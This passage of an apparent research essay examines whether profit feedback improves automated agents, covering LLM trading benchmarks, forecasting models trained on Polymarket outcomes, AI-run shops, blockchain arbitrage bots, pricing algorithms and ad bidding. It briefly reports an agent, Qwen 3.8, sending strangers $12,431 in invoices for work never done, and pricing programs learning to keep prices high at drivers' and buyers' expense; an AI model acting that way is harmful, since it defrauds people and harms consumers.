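Better base models didn't help here either. The researchers replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in decision quality, although Claude Fable 5 cost about 25 times as much to run as qwen3.7-plus. The replay used frozen situations over seven days, so it could have missed an advantage that takes longer to appear.

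### Two runs of the same model

A benchmark can replay a market period that happens only once in live trading. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade 56 large American stocks in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and 2026 up to November. The agents made decisions every five trading days and saw each headline only after it was published.

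Pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed, a number that sets the random parts of a test, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. The seed itself may not matter much, because runs with the same seed also differed by 5.4 points, though some of these used slightly different versions of the code. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can make different trades each time.

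If results follow a bell curve, an average gap of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of 4.6 points for a single run. Confirming that one model is 2 points better than another in the same period would then take about 43 runs of each, whereas profit feedback in a real market comes from only one run. Even 86 runs would account only for the agents' randomness, because all the runs would cover the same trading days.

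Wang also split each return into the part that came from holding the market or common types of stock and a remainder, called alpha, which should reflect any skill at picking stocks. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The test is weak, since a single run needed an alpha of about 14% a year to pass, but the average alpha across all runs was −2.3%.

The 9,101 trades provide better evidence because there are so many. Wang compared each one with the same trade in a random stock from the same industry. On average, the agents ranked at the 54th percentile of these random trades, where no skill would give the 50th. The agents also did about as well without any news, or with news about the wrong company.

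The models followed rules reliably. An instruction to keep 30% of the money in cash during risky periods cut one model's stock holdings by about 30 percentage points in all six paired tests and reduced the largest fall in value by 9.4 points. A person supplied this improvement, as with DXAP's exit rule. Wang tested small and mid-sized models on some of the world's most closely watched stocks, so a stronger model might do better in a less competitive market.

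### The profitable agents of 2025

Earlier studies were more encouraging. Two 2025 benchmarks, StockBench and Agent Market Arena, reported agents that traded at a profit. StockBench replayed several months of stock prices, and Agent Market Arena used live prices and news.

Both designs deal well with memorized prices. When Wang gave GPT-5.6 Luna no data and asked how individual stocks had moved in 2022, its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. StockBench avoids this problem by using only months after the models' training data ended, and a live arena avoids it because the prices don't exist yet.

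But these safeguards make the tests short. Over four months, an agent needs a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 to reach a t-statistic of 2. LiveTradeBench, a similar live test, lasted 50 trading days, which raises the requirement to 4.5. Few funds achieve a ratio that high, and a benchmark with many models also has to allow for the chance that the top model was lucky.

Ranking agents by return is also a problem because almost any agent that holds stocks makes money in a rising market. In 2022 all six of Wang's models lost less than the market index, but only because they kept much of their money in cash. The profits reported in the 2025 studies are poor evidence of skill, though they may well have been real. They are evidence of improvement only if the same agents did better later because of what they had earned.

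*Alpha Arena*, a contest run by the company nof1, has the advantage of using real money. It gave six models $10,000 each to trade perpetual futures. But each model had only one account, so the final ranking doesn't separate differences between models from the variation that would have appeared between two accounts of the same model. nof1 also publishes profits without the kind of detailed logs that Barton and colleagues used to find out why their agents lost.

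### Training on real outcomes

Prediction markets offer a cleaner signal than trading profits because every question eventually has an answer. A developer can also train a model on thousands of old questions without waiting for new ones.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small model on recent market questions and news headlines. It matched or beat the accuracy of o1, then a leading OpenAI model, and its bets returned more than 10% in a simulation of trading on Polymarket. This is probably the best evidence that feedback from real events can improve a forecasting model. However, the model was rewarded for accurate forecasts rather than profit, and nobody had to take the other side of its simulated bets.

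In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained the model to find its own evidence. The model made eight attempts at each of 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, searching the web through filters that removed anything published after the forecast date. An attempt that gave an event probability p earned 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Training then made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

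Training on outcome feedback brought the model's stated probabilities closer to the actual frequencies, cutting its calibration error by 31%. It also led the model to search less and almost always submit a forecast, whereas the untrained version had failed to submit one 21% of the time. But the trained model's average squared error (Brier score) was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The market's own prices scored 0.189. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256 with the same tools, so the questions were hard for it too.

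A worse score than the market's doesn't prove that an agent would lose money. Say the agent buys p − p_m contracts at the market price p_m, or sells them if that number is negative. Its profit is (p − p_m)(y − p_m). Averaging over many questions and rearranging gives

average profit = ½ (B_market − B_agent + D)

where the B terms are the two Brier scores and D is the average squared difference between the agent's forecasts and the prices. An agent can therefore forecast worse than the market and still profit, provided that it disagrees with the market strongly enough and its disagreements contain some information. For Afifi and colleagues' model, the typical disagreement would have to exceed 25 percentage points before fees.

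If a model's disagreements with the market price contained useful information, a model that could see the price should be able to beat it by moving slightly from the price towards its own forecast. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the prices, the models scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the market. Today's models seem to know little about these questions that traders haven't already included in the price.

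Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, moved away from using outcomes as a training signal, which they call slow and noisy. Answers can take months to arrive, and forecasts with flawed reasoning were right about as often as those without detected errors. The researchers instead had another language model grade the quality of the research and reasoning, without telling it the outcome.

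| Version of the model | Brier score on 126 Polymarket questions |
|---|---|
| Untrained, with ordinary search tools | 0.221 |
| With a tool for summarising its evidence and current forecast | 0.193 |
| After training on examples that used the tool | 0.162 |
| After reinforcement learning on the grades | 0.147 |
| Market price | 0.134 |

About four-fifths of the improvement came from the new tool and the examples, before any reinforcement learning began. None of it came from profit or from the answers to the questions. The final model was better than several much larger ones but worse than the market. The questions covered only six days, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

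These projects trained a model once on a fixed set of old questions or graded attempts. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes an environment that trains agents on new questions as their answers become known, which is closer to what an agent in a changing market would need. Its feedback is still based on forecast accuracy rather than profit.

### Shops that improved

The clearest example of improvement in an agent-run business is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which the company's Claude models ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, provided the equipment and software. In the first phase, the agent lost money, partly because staff persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes below cost. In the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

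Anthropic had replaced the original model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had also rewritten the instructions and added a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Nobody trained a model on the shop's results. Anthropic made many of these changes at around the same time, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The customers had also grown tired of haggling, which would have raised profits even without the other changes.

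Anthropic also tried putting more pressure on the agent to make money by adding a second agent as chief executive, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the chief executive, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

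Simulated businesses make it easier to isolate the effect of the model. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. On a leaderboard from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, compared with $9,619 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored $11,182 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 $10,937, a difference well within the margin of error. Every model faces the same kind of business, so the gain from Sol to Astra came from a new base model. All of these scores are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI, a research group.

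The range was even wider in CEO-Bench, a Princeton University benchmark in which a model runs a simulated start-up for 500 days with $1 million. According to 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report, most models went bankrupt, but Claude Fable 5 finished its best run with $47 million. The model cannot see what customers want or how much they will pay, so it has to work this out from subscriptions, cancellations and complaints, and adjust its plans.

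The CEO-Bench results are the strongest evidence here for learning from business results. A model that does well in CEO-Bench probably uses feedback effectively within a run, without any change to its parameters. If so, better base models could make profit feedback more valuable. But the ability to use the feedback came from the model's original training. These benchmarks also don't measure whether a model's experience in one business improves its performance in the next.

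### Real customers

Good results in simulation have not yet carried over to shops open to the public. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to run a store in San Francisco. An early report, Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, put its losses at about $13,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that it was still losing money in September. A Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona is also unprofitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the language model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

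Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, compared three of the newest models in real online businesses. Each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and all 15 lost money. The businesses had bank accounts, web hosting and advertising budgets, and they ran for 77 hours without human help (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Range of losses |
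|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 to $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 to $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 to $311 |

Economic selection would have favoured Astra, the only model that sold nothing. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs says that Astra calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable choice, and that it based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data. The choice was correct over 77 hours, but an investor who rewarded it would end up with agents that avoid spending. Claude's businesses found customers, and some might have become profitable with more time. Astra's lead over Claude could also be luck, because the $114 gap is only about 1.3 standard errors with five businesses each.

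Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar test in which inactivity was also common. Seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Nearly all of them spent most of that time in a sleep mode, and none earned any revenue. One agent, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had never done, which Bottleneck Labs cancelled at once.

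## What profit rewards besides capability: arbitrage bots and pricing algorithms

Most of the language-model agents earned too little, and too erratically, for profit to be much use as feedback. A busy blockchain arbitrage bot, by contrast, can trade thousands of times a day, and its operator learns within seconds whether a trade made money. This makes these bots a good test of the fourth premise, that profit rewards capability and not something else. With feedback this fast, the bots that survive should have the traits that make money, and the records are detailed enough to identify those traits.

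### How an arbitrage bot makes money

*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case from November 2018. Someone had offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot bought some of the tokens on the same exchange for 0.14 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) and sold them to that person for 0.93 ether, which brought in about $267. It put both trades into a single transaction, which the blockchain carries out completely or not at all, so the bot could not end up holding tokens it had failed to sell.

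Other bots could see the same opportunity, so a bot had to pay to go first. Two bots raised their fees against each other 85 times in under 14 seconds. The winning fee per unit of computation was only 0.2% higher than the losing one. The winner paid about $5, and the loser paid about $1.50 for its failed attempt.

Arbitrage between a blockchain exchange and an ordinary one, such as Binance, is a larger business. It works as follows:

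1. Prices on Binance move continuously, but prices on Ethereum's exchanges can change only when a new block arrives, every 12 seconds. In between, a bot notices that token A has become cheap on Ethereum compared with Binance.
2. The bot sends an order to buy A with token B to one or more block builders, which are companies that assemble transactions into blocks. It adds a tip, usually a share of the revenue it expects.
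3. The builders bid against one another to have their block published. Larger tips allow a builder to bid more.
4. If a builder that included the order wins, the bot receives its tokens. Within a second or two it sells A on Binance and buys back B.

If the bot buys x units of A for y units of B, and P_A and P_B are the Binance prices at the end, then

profit = x P_A − y P_B − Binance's fees − network fee − tip to the builder

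The first two terms depend on finding a price gap and trading the right amount. The tip and the chance of the trade getting into the block both depend on the bot's relationship with the builder.

### The early market

Daian and colleagues ran their own bot in 2017 and captured 58% of the opportunities it tried for. They estimated that such a bot could earn about $2,500 a day. Other bots outcompeted theirs soon after they published their results, and most of the bots that were profitable in 2019 had entered the market shortly after publication.

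Single bots often dominated the market for months and then disappeared. One leader left in late 2017 and another around March 2018. Daian and colleagues attribute such exits to a failure to update the bots' strategies. Economic selection should produce this pattern. But the researchers identified bots by account address and did not try to group addresses by operator. Owners may have replaced some of the bots that disappeared, in which case the improvement would have come from redesign.

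Some improvement also came from outside the market. Ethereum charges for computation, and Daian and colleagues helped release a tool that let bots store up cheap computation and use it later. No bot had discovered the tool by trial and error. It also made bots' bids look larger to miners than they were. Bots then paid for far less computation, and they needed the tool to compete.

### Three searchers with 90% of the market

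Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, studied arbitrage between Ethereum and Binance from August 2023 to March 2025. They estimate that 19 major searchers (operators of arbitrage bots) took in $233.8 million from 7.2 million arbitrages, before paying builders. That is about $32 per arbitrage, or a tenth of a percent of the amount traded.

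The market became much more concentrated over those 19 months. Until October 2024, 23 searchers handled almost all of the volume (the revenue estimate leaves out four of them because their selling times were unclear). After that, only 14 remained active, and by early 2025 there were 11, three of which handled 90% of the volume. Meanwhile, the number of arbitrages per day rose about sevenfold.

The three leaders were Wintermute, SCP and a searcher that Wu and colleagues call Kayle. Each had close ties to a different builder. SCP and the builder beaverbuild belong to one business, as do Wintermute and the builder rsync. Kayle appears to have had an exclusive deal with the builder Titan.

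| Searcher | Tie to a builder | Volume | Revenue | Paid to builders | Profit | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | Same business as rsync | $74.8bn | $71.4m | $47.1m | $24.3m | 21% |
| SCP | Same business as beaverbuild | $63.5bn | $71.1m | $57.4m | $13.7m | 19% |
| Kayle | Probable deal with Titan | $41.0bn | $28.3m | $16.0m | $12.3m | 28% |
| Shen | None | $12.3bn | $18.1m | $6.3m | $11.8m | 53% |
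| Maokai | None | $0.6bn | $4.4m | $1.1m | $3.3m | 70% |
| Graves | Sends everything to Titan | $0.2bn | $0.17m | $0.35m | −$0.18m | −272% |

The leaders kept less of each trade's revenue than most independent searchers did. When their own builder won the block, Wintermute and SCP passed almost 90% of their revenue to it. A business that runs both the searcher and the builder is only moving this money between its own accounts, and the transfer lets the builder bid more, win more blocks and include more of the searcher's trades. An independent searcher pays the builder only what it must, so it keeps more revenue per trade but gets fewer trades.

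A bot's recorded profit can therefore be a poor measure of how well it is doing. Beaverbuild made $66.7 million from building blocks, while SCP made $11.1 million from its trades in those blocks. An investor who looked only at SCP would see a seventh of the combined profit. Graves appears to have traded at a heavy loss because it paid Titan about twice what it earned, but it may have received refunds that do not appear on the blockchain.

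Profit margins also changed for reasons unrelated to trading skill. After rsync lost most of its share of the builder market in 2024, Wintermute's margin quickly recovered, apparently because Wintermute stopped paying so much to support rsync.

This market seems to have selected mainly for access. Kayle was a minor searcher until about June 2024, when its payments to Titan surged and both companies grew quickly. On days when Kayle's trades in Titan's blocks made up more of the market's arbitrage volume, Titan also built a larger share of all blocks (correlation 0.74), and the relationship persisted into the next day. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a feedback loop in which Kayle's tips help Titan win blocks and Titan's blocks carry more of Kayle's trades.

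Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a builder that wins more blocks will carry more of everyone's trades. The leaders may also have already been better traders, which would have made them attractive partners. Wu and colleagues could not see the trades on Binance and had to infer when each searcher sold, so they couldn't measure trading skill separately. Shen made more than four times as much profit per dollar traded as SCP, but this doesn't prove that it was more skilled, because it also traded less popular tokens, where price gaps are wider and large trades are harder.

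### Zero profit on Base

Base is a faster and cheaper network built on top of Ethereum. It changed its rules several times in 2025 and 2026, and Wu and Öz (2026), in *To Wait or To Probe*, used these changes as a natural experiment. They compared two main designs of arbitrage bot. A targeted bot works out a profitable route in advance and then submits a transaction that follows it. A scanning bot keeps submitting transactions that look for a route while they run, and trades only if they find one. (A third type checks a single chosen route before trading.)

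Scanning bots succeeded in less than 5% of their attempts, compared with more than 42% for targeted bots. Scanning bots made 23% of the arbitrages but 95% of the failed attempts, and used a fifth of the network's computing capacity. Scanning could still be profitable because failed attempts cost little and the bots could find routes that nobody had listed in advance.

Wu and Öz describe the competition with a model in which new bots enter as long as they can expect a profit. Let m_T and m_S be the numbers of targeted and scanning bots. Each design can reach opportunities worth v_T or v_S per period, and running one bot costs K_T or K_S. Scanning transactions are heavy, so they fit into the earliest profitable part of a block only with probability η. In that case all bots have an equal chance, and otherwise only the targeted bots compete. The expected profits are

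targeted: η v_T / (m_T + m_S) + (1 − η) v_T / m_T − K_T

scanning: η v_S / (m_T + m_S) − K_S

If both designs are in use, entry drives both profits to zero. Write κ = v/K for the value a design can reach per dollar of cost. The second equation then gives m_T + m_S = η κ_S. Substituting this into the first gives

m_T = (1 − η) κ_T / (1 − κ_T/κ_S)

Suppose κ_T is 100, κ_S is 200 and η is 0.8. The market then supports 40 targeted bots and 120 scanning bots. If a rule change lowers η to 0.6, it supports 80 targeted bots and 40 scanning bots. If η falls to 0.5, the scanning bots disappear. The average bot earns nothing in all three cases, although the mix of bots changes.

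As with trading firms, bots' profits can stay flat even as all the bots improve. If all bots halve their costs, both values of κ double and the market supports twice as many bots, but each still makes no profit. A bot can keep making a profit only if it has something that new entrants cannot copy, such as a builder that belongs to the same business.

### A different mix of bots or better bots

On 7 July 2025, Base began dividing its two-second blocks into 200-millisecond slices. The early slices have little room, so heavy scanning transactions were more likely to miss them. Wu and Öz compared the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after. The number of active bots fell from 983 to 462, and the share that used scanning fell from 63% to 25%.

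Of the 174 bots active in both periods, 167 kept the same design, so most of the change came from bots leaving and others arriving. The scanning bots that left had also checked the state of an exchange more times before a successful trade than the other scanning bots had.

| Scanning bots | Number | Median checks before a trade | Median computation per arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after the change | 741 | 57 | 855,000 units |
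| Arrived after the change | 120 | 46 | 630,000 units |
| Stayed | 37 | 39 before, 12 after | 662,000 before, 437,000 after |

The bots that stayed were lighter from the start, which is a sign of selection. They also improved, cutting their checks by more than two-thirds. For an individual survivor, that cut was larger than its initial gap with the bots that left. But only 37 scanning bots stayed and 741 left, so Wu and Öz conclude that selection mattered much more than adaptation.

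This comparison can't fully separate selection from redesign. Wu and Öz note that to switch a bot from scanning to targeting, its operator would probably have to deploy a new program, perhaps under a new address. In the data, that would look like one bot leaving and another arriving, even if the same engineer had written both. Scanning bots had also been declining since mid-June, as a boom in AI-related tokens ended. Wu and Öz doubt that this explains the whole shift, because the scanning bots' share of trading volume had held steady until the rule change.

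The average success rate of targeted bots rose from 36% to 44%, but this is weak evidence that they became more skilled. Shorter slices leave less time for an opportunity to disappear between a bot finding it and trading on it, so even an unchanged bot would have succeeded more often. The group also included many new bots.

The new rule penalised heavy attempts but not frequent ones. The remaining scanning bots became lighter, but each made more than four times as many failed attempts per week as before. Although there were 80% fewer scanning bots, their total number of failed attempts rose slightly, from 68.4 million to 70.5 million.

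A later rule change favored bots that earned more from their scanning. From December 2025 to February 2026, Base raised its minimum fee in five steps, to 25 times its first level. Scanning bots fell from 22% to 8% of active bots, but the median number of checks among those remaining rose from 14 to 21. Heavy scanning survived where it found valuable trades, while bots that made many attempts for little return tended to leave. Base's developers had effectively decided which trait would be profitable, as the market's designers had in the arithmetic experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues.

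The less efficient design also had an advantage in new conditions. In September 2025, two newly launched tokens created many unfamiliar trading routes, and 504 scanning bots were active over four weeks, 464 of them only in those weeks. Once the routes were well known, targeted bots took the largest share of the trade in both tokens. A stable market can therefore remove bots that would be useful in the next unfamiliar one, although in this case operators could quickly deploy new ones.

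### Pricing algorithms that learned to charge more

The early Ethereum bots may also have found that they could earn more by competing less. Daian and colleagues observed that bots increasingly raised their bids by only 12.5%, the minimum the most common Ethereum software accepted. In their model, two bots can sustain such small raises if each threatens to bid away all the profit when the other breaks the pattern. Slower bidding leaves more money for the bots and less for the miners, though Daian and colleagues do not claim that the bots had fully learned to cooperate.

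Economists have studied this possibility in detail for programs that set prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms whose prices were set by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program chose from 15 prices and could see both firms' previous prices, which gives 225 possible situations. It kept a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from charging each price in each situation, 3,375 entries in all. After each period, it updated one entry:

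new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives future profits. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. This is a very pure form of learning from returns, because the programs' only information about the market was prices and their own profits.

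The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. On a scale where 0 is the competitive level of profit and 1 is the monopoly level, they reached between 0.7 and 0.9. With four firms, they still reached 0.56. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The researchers interpreted the second program's price cut as a punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

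With typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or eight years if each period lasted five minutes. Few markets stay the same for that long. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a firm could train its program in a simulation within seconds. But the training did not transfer well. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit measure fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. The programs then relearned in less than a tenth of the original time. In the tests reported in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), however, high prices vanished outside the training environment and did not return with more practice.

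Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, question whether the programs had learned to punish. They trained 1,024 pairs, then stopped the learning and tested what each program would do. The high prices and apparent punishment appeared again. But in 960 pairs, a program also cut its price after its rival raised its own, even though a price rise gives no reason to punish. A single price cut usually lost money, but the best possible series of price changes would have raised a program's profit by an average of 17.5%, and prices stayed high because neither program had discovered this.

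Calvano and colleagues had found much smaller missed profits, usually below 0.5%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe those as losses from a single step, while their own figure allows for a sequence of moves. Other work supports their view that high prices do not require sophisticated strategies. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes studies in which programs that explore too little reach high prices even though they have too little memory to make threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically how high prices can become fixed once experimentation ends. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learners that explore enough do not collude in at least one standard pricing model.

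These objections strengthen the case against the fourth premise. Programs that had learned to punish price cuts and then return to high prices would at least have acquired a strategic skill, but if they just failed to find a better strategy, their high profits came partly from a shared lack of skill. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly stop using an algorithm that grossly failed to optimise. But a firm would see only that its profits were well above the competitive level, and would have no obvious reason to suspect that it could be earning another 17.5%.

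### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show how common this is in real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly around the summer of 2017.

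Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand to predict whether a station would adopt. In a summary of the study, Clark and Ershov (2023) report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with areas where none did. According to the published version, margins did not rise in these areas if only some stations adopted, or at stations without local competitors.

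Weaker competition explains this pattern more convincingly than better demand forecasts do, because better forecasts should also benefit a station without competitors. Once every station in an area had adopted a pricing algorithm, the stations were also more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

The evidence has important gaps. The researchers inferred adoption from the kind of pricing behaviour that the software is supposed to produce, so a brand that changed its general pricing policy in 2017 could have affected both the measures of adoption and the margins. They also couldn't see which software each station used. Competing stations may have bought the same program, and their shared supplier could have coordinated their prices. The higher margins also don't show that the software learned from its own profits how to raise them,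 because a programmer could have written a rule to match price cuts.

If software did raise these margins, though, the fourth premise has a serious problem. A station owner would see higher profits and renew the contract, and the supplier would have more money to develop the next version. Profit feedback would be working quickly and accurately, but drivers would pay more for the same petrol.

### How much of the skill is useful elsewhere

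Competition for profit probably did make arbitrage bots better. Daian and colleagues found that competing bots greatly reduced their reaction times, much as firms on stock exchanges did, and used less computation for similar trades. Later bots combined trades across several exchanges in one transaction to get better prices. On Base, the scanning bots that survived came to do the same job with a third of the checks, either because they learned to or because their owners changed them. Arbitrage also helps other traders by keeping prices consistent between exchanges.

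Some of this ability carries over to similar markets. Wu and colleagues note that Wintermute and SCP are also leading "solvers", which compete to find the best way to carry out other people's trades. Solving takes many of the same skills, such as simulating trades and managing a stock of tokens. It also benefits from the same capital and connections, so the firms' success in both markets doesn't show how much skill carried over.

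The benefit shrinks as the new market differs more from the old one. Scanning suits networks where failed attempts are cheap, but Wu and Öz expect Ethereum to favour targeted bots because failures there are expensive. The pricing programs lost most of their advantage when they met a new rival in an otherwise identical market. Getting faster at arbitrage would not make any of these bots better at writing software or answering a customer's question.

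People seem to have arranged the deals with builders and built the companies in these markets, while the bots only traded on the results. Copying the winning bot's code would not reproduce its advantage, because the copy would not have a contract with the builder. A more general agent might learn more from the same rewards. If it learned that access matters, negotiated a deal with a builder and used the same approach in another industry, profit would be rewarding an ability that is useful in many places.

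## Automated advertising and the use of clicks in place of profit

Advertising offers the clearest evidence that commercial feedback can improve automated systems, even though profit from advertising is hard to measure. Unlike the operator of an arbitrage bot, a shop that buys an advertisement may never know whether it made money, because it can't see which customers would have come anyway. Developers train advertising systems on proxies for profit, which are measurable quantities such as clicks or predicted sales. These systems also depend on platforms that collect huge numbers of clicks and on engineers who choose what to train on.

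### How an automated bidder works

When someone opens a page with space for an ad, the platform holds an auction for that single view. The advertiser sets a budget and a goal, and the platform's software places the bids.

The software first predicts what the view is worth. If a click is worth $1 to the advertiser and this person has a 2% chance of clicking, the view is worth 2 cents. A bidder with a limited budget can't buy every view that is worth its price, so it has to be selective. Let v be the value of a view and p the price of winning it. To get the most value from the budget, the bidder should buy the views with the highest v/p and stop when the money runs out. In other words, there is some cutoff 1/a, and the bidder should buy a view whenever

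v/p ≥ 1/a, which is the same as p ≤ a × v

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid. A bidder that always bids a × v therefore wins exactly the right views, so it can control the whole campaign by adjusting one number, a.

The right value of a depends on the prices and visitors still to come, so the software has to keep adjusting it. Many platforms use a feedback controller, which works much like a car's cruise control. If a campaign was meant to spend $50 by noon and has spent only $30, the controller raises the bids. It reacts to the size of the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The controller doesn't learn from the results it responds to, so tomorrow it will react to the same shortfall in the same way.

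*Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform added learning to its bidding controller. Once a day, a neural network uses each campaign's budget, remaining days and recent results to adjust how strongly the controller reacts to current and accumulated errors. It can lower each of these two settings by a fixed percentage, leave it unchanged or raise it, which gives nine options. The network's reward is based on changes in cost per click and in the share of the budget spent, relative to the default settings. The reward gives more weight to low cost early in a campaign and to spending the remaining budget near the end.

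Pinterest deliberately gave the network very little freedom, because a network that set bids directly could badly overspend or underspend, and engineers would struggle to find out why. In a seven-day live test, the network cut the average cost per click by 0.25%, a statistically significant reduction, and Pinterest's revenue stayed about the same. Over the two months after launch, costs were 0.7% to 1% lower than in a small amount of traffic that kept the default settings. Zhou and colleagues did not test the later figures for statistical significance because the comparison group was so much smaller.

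### Learning from logs

Other platforms let trained models plan or set the bids themselves, but rarely let the models learn by trial and error with advertisers' money. *DRIVE* (2026) calls such learning generally impractical because experimental bids can be expensive. Most developers train the models on logs of past campaigns instead.

In *Enhancing Generative Auto-bidding with Offline Reward Evaluation and Policy Search*, Mou, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a bidder for the Chinese shopping platform Taobao from 200,000 records of past bidding by 10,000 advertisers. They trained one network, the evaluator, to predict a campaign's performance from its spending path. They trained a second network, the planner, to propose spending paths that the evaluator scored highly.

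The evaluator is reliable only for paths similar to those in the logs. When given two unfamiliar paths, it ranked them correctly about 75% of the time. Mou and colleagues therefore added two penalties to keep the planner close to the logged paths. Without them, the planner spent the budget too fast or left much of it unspent. In live tests, one penalty raised sales by 1.1% and the other by 1.8%.

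*PRO-Bid* (2026), *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* (2026) and *SEGB* (2026) report live tests of similar systems on other shopping platforms.

| Source | Platform | Length of live test | Main reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Pinterest | 7 days | 0.25% lower cost per click |
| Mou and colleagues | Taobao | 19 days | 3.0% more sales than a leading earlier method |
| *Beyond Single-Episode Optimization* | AliExpress | 21 days | 3.4% more sales |
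| *PRO-Bid* | A large shopping platform | 7 days | 7.1% more sales |
| *SEGB* | JD.com | Not given | 10.2% increase in "target cost" |

These gains are hard to compare because the platforms measured different things against different baselines. Even within one test, the size of the gain depends on the measure. On AliExpress, average sales rose by 3.4% and average spending by 2.0%, so sales per dollar spent rose by about 1.4% across the whole group. The paper reports a gain of 5.65%, apparently because it averages the ratio over campaigns, which gives small campaigns as much weight as large ones.

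Sales here are also the value of the goods sold, before the sellers' costs. *PRO-Bid* is one step further from profit because it uses the sales expected for the rest of the day to guide its bids, as actual sales are too rare and arrive too late. The "self-evolved" in *SEGB*'s full title refers to refinement on stored data before the bidder goes live. That refinement seems to have produced a fairly general bidder, since the gain was even larger (18%) for more than 500 new campaigns.

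### Fifty conversions

An individual campaign gets little data of its own. A conversion is a purchase, sign-up or other action that the advertiser is paying for. According to Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it*, a bidding strategy may need around 50 conversions, or three times the usual delay between click and conversion, to adjust to a new goal. In updated help text quoted by the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable, Google puts the learning phase at 7 to 14 days and warns that changing the budget or target restarts it.

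Meta likewise counts a campaign's conversions from its last significant edit. The advertising-software company Madgicx says that Meta's threshold is 50 conversions in seven days and that Meta has cut it to 10 for some campaigns.

Fifty conversions are enough to tell an ad that sells from one that doesn't, but not for much more. A count of 50 varies by about √50, or 7, through luck alone, which is 14%. If two versions of an ad differ by a fraction g, the number of conversions each needs for an expected t-statistic of 2 is about

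n = 8/g²

Detecting a 3% improvement like Taobao's takes almost 9,000 conversions per version. Few advertisers have that many, but a platform can pool conversions across campaigns. Pinterest trains one network on all the campaigns it manages, and Google uses data from an advertiser's previous campaigns to shorten the learning period. In effect, the platform does most of the learning, and each campaign needs only small adjustments. An agent that sells essays on its own website would not have this pooled data.

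### AdLlama

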